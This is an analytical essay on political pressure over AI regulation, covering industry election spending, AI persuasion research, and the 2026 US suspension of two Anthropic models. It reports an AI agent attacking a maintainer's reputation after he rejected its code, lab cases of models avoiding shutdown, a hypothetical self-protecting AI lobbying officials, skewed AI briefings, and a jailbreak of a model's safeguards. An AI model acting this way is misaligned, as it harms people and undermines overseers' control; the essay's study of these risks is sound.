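The industry did much worse in competitive races in November. The table gives the general-election results that Gage reports, with one addition for Kansas from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

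| Group | What it wanted | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter rules | Lost the three races Gage classes as competitive (the South Carolina Senate seat and House seats in Montana and North Carolina); won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th District |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lighter rules | Its Senate candidates lost in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan |
| Public First | Stronger rules | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
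| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Stronger rules | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where estimates of its spending on the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt Graham.

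Combining crypto and AI spending can make AI companies look more willing to spend on competitive races than they were. White found that nearly three-quarters of the two industries' money had gone to competitive races, but $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of the rest went to primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on the New York race.

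In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the first three primary winners backed by Leading the Future as all but certain to reach Congress, because they were running in Republican areas. But one of them, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

Neither side has conceded much. Leading the Future told reporters it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who cared, and it still has just over $20 million. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though most of the Republicans it backed had lost.

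### Whether the money had any effect

The results mostly followed party lines. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and all three candidates whom Leading the Future backed in competitive races were Republicans who lost. They might have lost by more without the money. The groups that favoured regulation also mostly opposed Republicans, so the swing to the Democrats, rather than the groups' spending, may explain their targets' defeats. The swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

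The results are also little evidence of whether voters agreed with either side on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither message was about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Most of those measures concerned data centres, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41.

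A high success rate is no better as evidence, because the groups chose many of their winners for being likely to win. The main crypto network backed 74 clear or likely favourites, all of whom won, but its side won only 10 of the 18 competitive races it entered. White argues that such groups spread small sums among near-certain winners to reward loyalty and improve their record. The industry's direct donations follow a similar pattern. According to the tracker published by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, donors linked to AI companies gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Neither man was at any risk of losing his seat, so the donations can't have been meant to change who won, but they may make it easier for donors to get a meeting.

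Money may matter most before anyone votes, by discouraging legislators from sponsoring bills. Election results don't show this effect because they don't record the bills that nobody sponsored. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against the sponsor of one AI law may decide not to sponsor the next. With its remaining $20 million, Leading the Future could pay for two more campaigns of that size. If an attack would reduce a legislator's support by 10 units, one who sponsors a bill alone should expect to be attacked and lose all 10. If fifty legislators sponsor the bill together and two are attacked, each has a 4% chance of being a target and an expected loss of only 0.4 units. The money should therefore discourage the first few sponsors much more than it discourages a large coalition.

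This kind of deterrence is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI. Researchers could compare legislators who are about to retire with those who still have to face a primary, as the study of trade votes did with senators. At least one politician, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred and kept campaigning for AI safety rules after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that during his campaign for the state senate he criticised money from AI super PACs and technology oligarchs, and that he won. If more politicians find that the industry's opposition wins them votes, its spending could lower *a* instead of raising it. The November defeats probably made the threat less frightening.

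### When the developer is right

A developer may resist a suspension because it is a mistake. The developer's engineers have worked with the model for months and seen how millions of people use it, while the department head's staff may have had only a few weeks. Perhaps the staff's test gave the attacker tools that no real attacker has, and the true risk is 2%, not 15%. Society would then lose 5 from the suspension to avoid an expected loss of 2. An official who dismisses everything the company tells her because it has an interest in the outcome will keep making this mistake.

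An official can't tell whether a company is right from how hard it fights a restriction, because a company that believes its model is safe may fight as hard as one that knows it isn't. She can learn more from how the company handles its evidence. If it wants to inform her, it can give her staff the complete results, including the failures, and let them repeat the tests on the version that the public uses. It can also tell her before a test what score would persuade it to withdraw the model. If it criticizes tests only after seeing the results, she has much less reason to trust its objections.

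She can also compare what the company tells different people. If it warns her that a suspension would ruin it but assures investors that the effect on revenue would be small, at least one claim is wrong. She can also consider which audience the company chooses, because an advertisement in a marginal district gives her department nothing to check.

Many companies will both negotiate with regulators and campaign against them. A developer might negotiate over repairs with a department, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department in June 2026, while a group it funds campaigns against the officials involved. An official should still use good evidence from the developer, since the campaign doesn't make its test results false. Published records of meetings between companies and regulators would help outsiders see whether the negotiating or the campaigning came first, but they wouldn't show how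 much the threat of a campaign had affected the official.

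## Pressure from AI systems

AI systems can put pressure on an official in three ways. Unlike lobbying, campaign money and withheld test results, some of these don't require a person to decide to use them. A system might act on its own to stay in operation. People might use a system to protect it or another product. Or a system might be hard to withdraw simply because its users value it, as they did GPT-4o, even if neither the system nor anyone else is trying to keep it online.

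Users' attachment to a model, as with GPT-4o, can build up through selection. If developers keep the models that users defend and retire the ones nobody misses, those left in service will tend to be the ones officials find hardest to withdraw. Training models to please their users probably strengthens this tendency, though nobody appears to have measured it. Officials who face this kind of opposition have no culprit or deception to expose, because the users are real and mean what they write.

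### The case for a self-protecting system

The claim that an AI system could itself use politics to avoid a shutdown depends on five premises:

1. The system has aims that a shutdown would frustrate.
2. It understands what officials stand to gain and lose.
3. It can reach voters, officials or the officials' advisers.
4. Its influence on them is large enough to change the decision.
5. Nobody detects what it is doing in time.

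Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true. If they were independent, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But every premise except the one about aims becomes more likely as systems grow more capable. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a very capable system, and that each of those four premises is 80% likely if there is one and 20% likely if there isn't. Each premise alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all five are true is now about 10%.

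The premise about aims rests mainly on theory. A system can't finish a task after it is switched off, so almost any long-running goal gives it some reason to avoid a shutdown, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reports that models have sometimes acted to avoid a shutdown in laboratory tests, although Anthropic, which ran such tests, called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. However, many AI systems finish a task and stop, whereas a political campaign takes weeks, so the aim would have to last from one session to the next. It is also unclear what such a system would be protecting, since an agent that can switch between several companies' models would lose little if an official suspended one of them.

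The premise that an AI system understands electoral politics is easier to accept. Election dates, past margins and polls are public, and developers train their models on a lot of political journalism. It is less certain that a system would use this knowledge sensibly. The closest real event involved a volunteer, not an official.

### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to change a decision by damaging the reputation of the person who had made it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers required a human who understood the changes to take responsibility for any new code. When an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then searched his past work and personal information and published a post, with some invented details,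 accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Willison (2026) records in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also linked to the post in the discussion of its code, where the other maintainers could read it. The agent later apologised, and Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an AI agent working on their own computers. Six days after the attack, its operator came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account of a "social experiment" with very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and said they typically answered the agent's questions with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file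 described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be unpleasant, but no instruction to attack anyone.

Nobody can check this account, because the operator is anonymous and has not released full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The code, the attack and the apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, which is one reason he thinks no human wrote them. Willison finds it plausible that the agent acted alone, but notes that an operator could easily prompt an agent to do this while staying in full control.

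If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the agent worked out that he had power over a decision and tried to make refusal more painful for him. In the earlier model's terms, it tried to raise *a*. It could publish without anyone's permission, which also supports the premise about reach. But the agent was trying to get some code accepted, not to avoid being shut down. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, its account became inactive, and he reports no resistance. It also acted openly, publishing under its own name, and Shambaugh had responded publicly by the next day.

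Finding the person responsible was much harder. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. An official attacked by many such agents might never learn whether a rival, a developer or nobody had directed them.

### How well AI persuades

Researchers have tested AI's power to persuade much more thoroughly than the other premises. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking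 to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so a system would gain little by studying each voter. Training a model to persuade helped more, and raised a small model that anyone can download to about the level of a leading commercial one. Suspending the leading models would therefore not remove the ability to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

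AI now outperforms skilled people in written argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After further coaching, the debaters could match an AI system only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

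*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 British adults who talked to AI models about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A system trying to stay online might therefore not need to change anyone's mind. It could ask its most devoted users to write to a minister, much as TikTok called on its users in 2024, and hold a separate conversation with each of them.

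Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with the usual commercial features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began and eight weeks after. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of this group had seen the policy mentioned, and the researchers had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise the share to 60%.

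The hidden campaign moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.36. The hidden campaign shifted a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such a conversation.

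This is good evidence that a system could not shift public opinion unnoticed during everyday use. But people seldom bring up basic income, whereas someone who hears that the government may suspend their assistant is quite likely to ask the assistant about it. In a side experiment, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The conversations moved people's views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question the user has asked may therefore matter more than the main result suggests.

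### From a changed opinion to a changed decision

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports an experiment in which brief conversations with chatbots moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur in a real campaign, where opponents also respond.

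Much of the effect could disappear between a conversation and a vote. Suppose that one in ten of 100,000 voters has an open conversation with an AI system that argues against a suspension, and that 21% of them, or 2,100 people, change their minds, as in the hypothetical vote on basic income. If 14% of the change lasts until an election half a year later, roughly the share that lasted in the contest with the debaters, 294 people still hold the new opinion. If one in fifty of them votes on the issue, the official loses about six votes. If the conversations take place in the last week of the campaign and none of the change has faded, the official loses 42. This calculation mixes results from different studies and is only an illustration, but it suggests that AI persuasion would do the most damage when a decision or an election is days away.

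None of these experiments tested regulators, who have staff, legal duties and other sources of information. But forty thousand signatures could make a regulator think that *a* is high even if hardly any signers would change their vote. The petition experiment may therefore be better evidence about pressure on officials than the larger experiments on opinion.

### People who use AI to influence officials

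Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were clumsy, but they showed that one chatbot could deliver a political message to many users at once. In their work on the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that control the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models will argue for. For example, a developer facing a suspension order could have its model write letters opposing the order but decline to write letters supporting it.

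Cheap persuasion might also change what powerful people want from public opinion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that needs a majority and can pay to shift opinion. If the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, it gains by keeping the public close to evenly divided, because a small push can then win a majority for either policy. If two rival elites alternate in power, each may instead try to move opinion to where the other can't easily reverse it. The model is theoretical, and AI developers don't govern, but a company unsure which AI rules it will want next year might reason the same way.

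Someone who can make opposition look larger than it is may not need to persuade the public. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted on rules that would use fees to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

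GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". People ran the campaign. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and took credit for the result, and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described approaching more than half a million people in the region. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the regional gas utility, but he did not answer questions about who had paid.

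The number of emails and some oddities in them made the regulator's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address, and that another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five had been a random sample, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency drew no firm conclusion.

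It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the letters. Clevinger denies that his company used AI in this campaign, although it sells AI tools that personalise messages. A campaign adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he doubted the denial. Many later accounts, including those of California legislators, still treat the case as an established example of AI-generated comments.

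Insiders at the agency said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but its spokeswoman would not comment. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Nearly 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members worried about costs and the strain on the electric grid. The vote was 7 to 5, so even a small influence could have decided it, but nobody can show that the emails did.

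An emergency suspension of an AI model would probably not involve a public comment period, so a campaign like this is a greater threat to rules set beforehand, such as the test score at which a regulator must act. A campaign could also use the same methods to fill an official's inbox with complaints after she ordered a suspension.

### AI systems that brief officials

An AI system that helps prepare an official's briefing can influence her without reaching any voters. Suppose the department head's staff have forty test reports on a model and ask an AI assistant for a two-page summary. The assistant writes, truthfully, that 37 tests found no serious weakness, and lists the other three in an appendix. She doesn't notice that those three were the only tests of attacks on power grids. She puts the risk at 28%, whereas the full reports would have led her to put it at 35%. Because her threshold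 for acting is 30%, she waits.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with a recurring problem of Chinese emperors, who had the final say but could not read everything. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers came to control which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. Niu argues that AI systems can acquire the same kind of control by finding, ranking and summarising documents and then drafting the recommendation, even though the official still signs the decision. A busy official has good reason to rely on a polished draft, because approving it takes minutes and reconstructing the record behind it may take days.

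This can happen even if the assistant has no aim of its own. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and such models tend to agree with what their users appear to believe. If the staff's instructions reveal that the department fears a suspension, the summary may favour waiting. A system that did want to avoid restraint would have reason to influence officials this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention in their work on the debaters that AI systems might persuade the people who audit them. The department head would be in an especially awkward position if her staff used the model under review to summarise its own test results.

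There is little evidence that this happens. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He reads this as consistent with officials absorbing failures before the public hears of them. But more capable administrations may have fewer failures to begin with, and the comparison doesn't measure AI advice directly. Nobody appears to have documented an oversight decision that changed because of an AI-written summary.

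That absence is weak reassurance, because a skewed summary would be hard to detect. Outsiders can see an attack on a blog, and thousands of emails from one company leave traces. But a summary that leaves out three important reports looks much like a good one, and usually only a few people could compare it with the originals.

### Remedies, and what they cost genuine participants

American legislators have focused on public comments. California's SB 1159 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026) passed its final votes 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). In Congress, Representative Higgins of Louisiana introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), which would apply to federal agencies.

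| | SB 1159 (California) | H.R. 9643 (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed on 30 September 2026 | A bill |
| Main rule | AI systems do not count as members of the public; nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a person took part | Agencies must check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment |
| Protection for genuine participants | People may use AI to help them take part, at roughly the volume an ordinary person could manage | The bill calls mass comments vital and leaves agencies' duty to consider them unchanged |
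| Treatment of mass campaigns | No separate rule | Agencies must label near-identical comments and may publish one example with a count |

The California and federal measures both have gaps. California's ban on impersonation applies only to people who use AI, so if Clevinger is telling the truth, it would not have covered the campaign that its author cited to support it. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would be little use for checking an emailed letter. The federal bill's label applies only to nearly identical comments, and an AI system can easily give every letter a different argument.

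Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the California bill because they thought it would hinder the public without doing much about fraud. AI can help people, including those with disabilities, write comments they would otherwise struggle to produce. The committee's amendments added protection for such uses, but an agency still has to decide how many letters an ordinary person could send.

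Identity checks also discourage real people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that online comments have made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part. Some of them will stay away if they fear an agency might leak their details. One planner suggests asking only for a postal code, which is less intrusive but easy to fake. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which measures against a surge of requests from AI agents may reduce fair access to government services.

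Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine comments and 20,000 fake ones. A check that stops 95% of the fakes but also deters a fifth of the real commenters would leave 800 genuine comments and 1,000 fake ones, so more than half of the remaining comments would still be fake.

Even if every public comment comes from a real person, officials may misjudge how strongly people feel once AI can write a long letter in seconds. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that agencies have treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cared enough to write it. A British service already drafts planning objections for residents who want to object. An agency could read comments for their arguments and evidence, and measure opinion with a random-sample survey, which nobody can flood with extra responses. But a survey would give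 the same weight to a clinic that depends on a model as to somebody who has never used it, so officials would still need to hear from the people most affected.

Disclosure rules impose a lighter burden, but they also achieve less. California already requires bots to identify themselves in some circumstances, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes that law as covering sales and votes in elections, which leaves out letters to a regulator. Labels may not make messages less persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on the debaters, cite earlier research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not reduce its effect on them. A label could still help an official recognise an organised campaign, but she might also discount a sincere letter because its author had used AI to translate it.

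Comment rules don't affect AI-written briefings. The department head could forbid her staff to use a model to assess itself, ask for a second summary from another developer's model, and have the assistant record which documents it used and which it left out. She could also hear directly from the testers who disagree with the recommendation. These precautions put no burden on the public, but they take time that she may not have in an emergency. Two models trained on similar text may also omit the same information, so someone on her staff would still have to read some of the original reports.

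## A test case: the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two new Anthropic models offline about a day after senior officials heard of a weakness in one of them, then let both return less than three weeks later. The people involved still disagree about what happened and why, but the case is the best test so far of how an elected government treats a warning about a popular AI system when an election is approaching.

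### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. The government knew about the launch beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Axios only that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

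Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the weakness, and Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the agency thought Fable's safeguards could be stripped away.

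Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. A senior White House official told Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026) that the government acted only after begging the company for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, just a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The reported times support parts of both stories. Anthropic's side dates the ultimatum to 1 p.m., and the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline would have passed. In between, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials three times, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to pull the model. The company therefore had an afternoon to respond, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government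 had presented its evidence only verbally.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a French citizen use Fable in Ohio, or to give many of its own engineers access. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

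Lutnick appears to have intended a general suspension, with the rule about foreigners as the legal route to it. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called him that night to point out that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary whose bureau administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they need not approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),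 another part of the Commerce Department. Treasury and White House officials joined the calls and the NSA had looked at the weakness, but their involvement was informal, and no procedure required the agencies to examine the evidence together and sign off on the decision.

### The talks and the return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the controls |
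| 15 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff meet Commerce officials in Washington |
| 16 June | The first talks end with the controls still in place |
| 17 June | Trump and Amodei attend the G7 summit in France, where allies call for cooperation on safety standards |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | Commerce allows approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
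| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

At first Anthropic tried to show that it had resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, a US official told Axios, and agency heads gave their approval one by one after further work. The main technical result was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

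### Three explanations

The administration says officials found a serious danger and lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with it. The NSA's assessment supports this. So does the rejection of the first repairs, which officials could have accepted if they had only wanted a way out. But Anthropic found that every model it tested, including older ones and a Chinese competitor, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at the company's request, concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work and that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed". *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals eventually signed the open letter, which argued that other models could do the same. Anthropic and the reviewer it chose are not neutral, but the wider group is harder to dismiss. If they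 were right, suspending Fable removed little risk, because an attacker could have used another model. Officials may have been sincere but greatly overestimated the danger.

In another version of the security explanation, the government needed time more than a repair. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. An 18-day suspension might have helped with that even if the new classifier achieved nothing. Nobody has said publicly which defences improved in the meantime.

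Critics of the administration suspect that it used the weakness as leverage in an existing quarrel. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. A couple of weeks before the June order, the administration also threatened export controls because a foreign telecommunications company with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), titled after an administration official's complaint about Anthropic, reports that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". One source suggested that if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak, a better attitude from the company might settle the matter. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary,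 Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

This is strong evidence of hostility, but weaker evidence that hostility caused the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. Bessent, who was among the first to press Amodei to pull the model, had earlier helped to repair relations with the company. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes to show that Anthropic was not a special case. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. Officials may also have restrained OpenAI partly to look even-handed. Perhaps the quarrel led officials to hear Amodei's technical objections as arrogance, rather than creating their alarm. Several of their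 complaints are more about his lack of seriousness than about the flaw itself.

Another possible reason for the government's retreat is that the suspension was doing too much harm to the American AI industry. An analyst at Deutsche Bank warned that businesses could not rely on a product that the government might switch off, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports concern that customers would turn to Chinese models they could run themselves. French and British politicians called for less dependence on American AI. By 19 June Trump was telling Axios (2026) that Anthropic was a national security threat "not now, but a week ago, maybe", and that he did not want to shut it down because the United States was beating China. Sacks, who had defended the controls on 13 June, was warning by the end of the month that restricting access to the best American models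 endangered the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The timing is consistent with a government retreat, but Anthropic made concessions too. It first argued that the finding did not justify a recall, but later built a new filter and accepted closer government involvement in its launches. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. Both sides had reasons to find a fix that each could call sufficient.

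These explanations are compatible. Officials might have acted out of real alarm, acted more harshly because they disliked the company, and relented sooner because allies and investors complained. To establish how much each factor mattered, researchers would need records that the government has not published.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
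| A real danger and a real repair | Government tests from before the order in which Fable helped attackers more than rival models did, and later tests in which the new filter removed the difference | Government tests in which rival models helped attackers just as much |
| Leverage in a quarrel | Messages from 11 and 12 June linking the order to the Pentagon dispute, or evidence that officials knowingly ignored the same weakness in other companies' models | An earlier plan to apply the same standard to every developer |
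| Retreat under pressure | Evidence that officials dropped a requirement after calls from allies, investors or businesses | A written standard from mid-June that Anthropic did not meet until the end of the month |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company had to do about it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that the department lifted the controls without explaining which change had satisfied it.

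### Why the midterms did not delay the order

These officials acted about a day after hearing the warning, although the simple model of election timing predicts that an official who hears one less than five months before a vote will wait. One likely reason is that Fable had been public for only three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals and companies in Britain were already using it, but few can have given up their old software or reorganised their staff around it, and Anthropic's earlier models were still available. Acting was therefore probably much less politically damaging than it would have been a year later.

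Blame for inaction would also have been unusually easy to assign. Six or more companies had warned senior officials, and the NSA had backed the warning, so if an attack had followed, journalists could have quickly established who knew and when. In the earlier examples, reducing the political damage from acting from 6 to 2 was enough to make the department head act on a 15% risk. If Fable's short time on the market reduced that damage by a similar proportion, the order may not have required unusual courage.

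No pollster appears to have asked about the order, so its effect on public support for the administration is unknown. The closest evidence is a February survey of 1,976 adults on the Pentagon dispute (Morning Consult, 2026), in which 47% thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. An industry-friendly think tank commissioned the poll, and respondents were judging a disagreement about military contracts, not a security flaw. YouGov's *Trump's job approval rebounds, Americans lack confidence in elections* (2026) reports that Trump's approval rose in a survey taken just after the order, but the United States and Iran reached a preliminary peace deal during the same days. The visible objections came from Trump's allies in the technology industry and from foreign governments.

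### Commitments, and the use of a repair

The administration threatened Anthropic by telephone and sent its order by private letter, so the theory of audience costs gives little reason to expect voters to punish it for backing down. Its public commitment was against strict regulation. Trump had first postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and then signed a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the controls that followed ten days later as the latest in a series of reversals. Critics noticed the inconsistency, but it did not stop the administration from acting.

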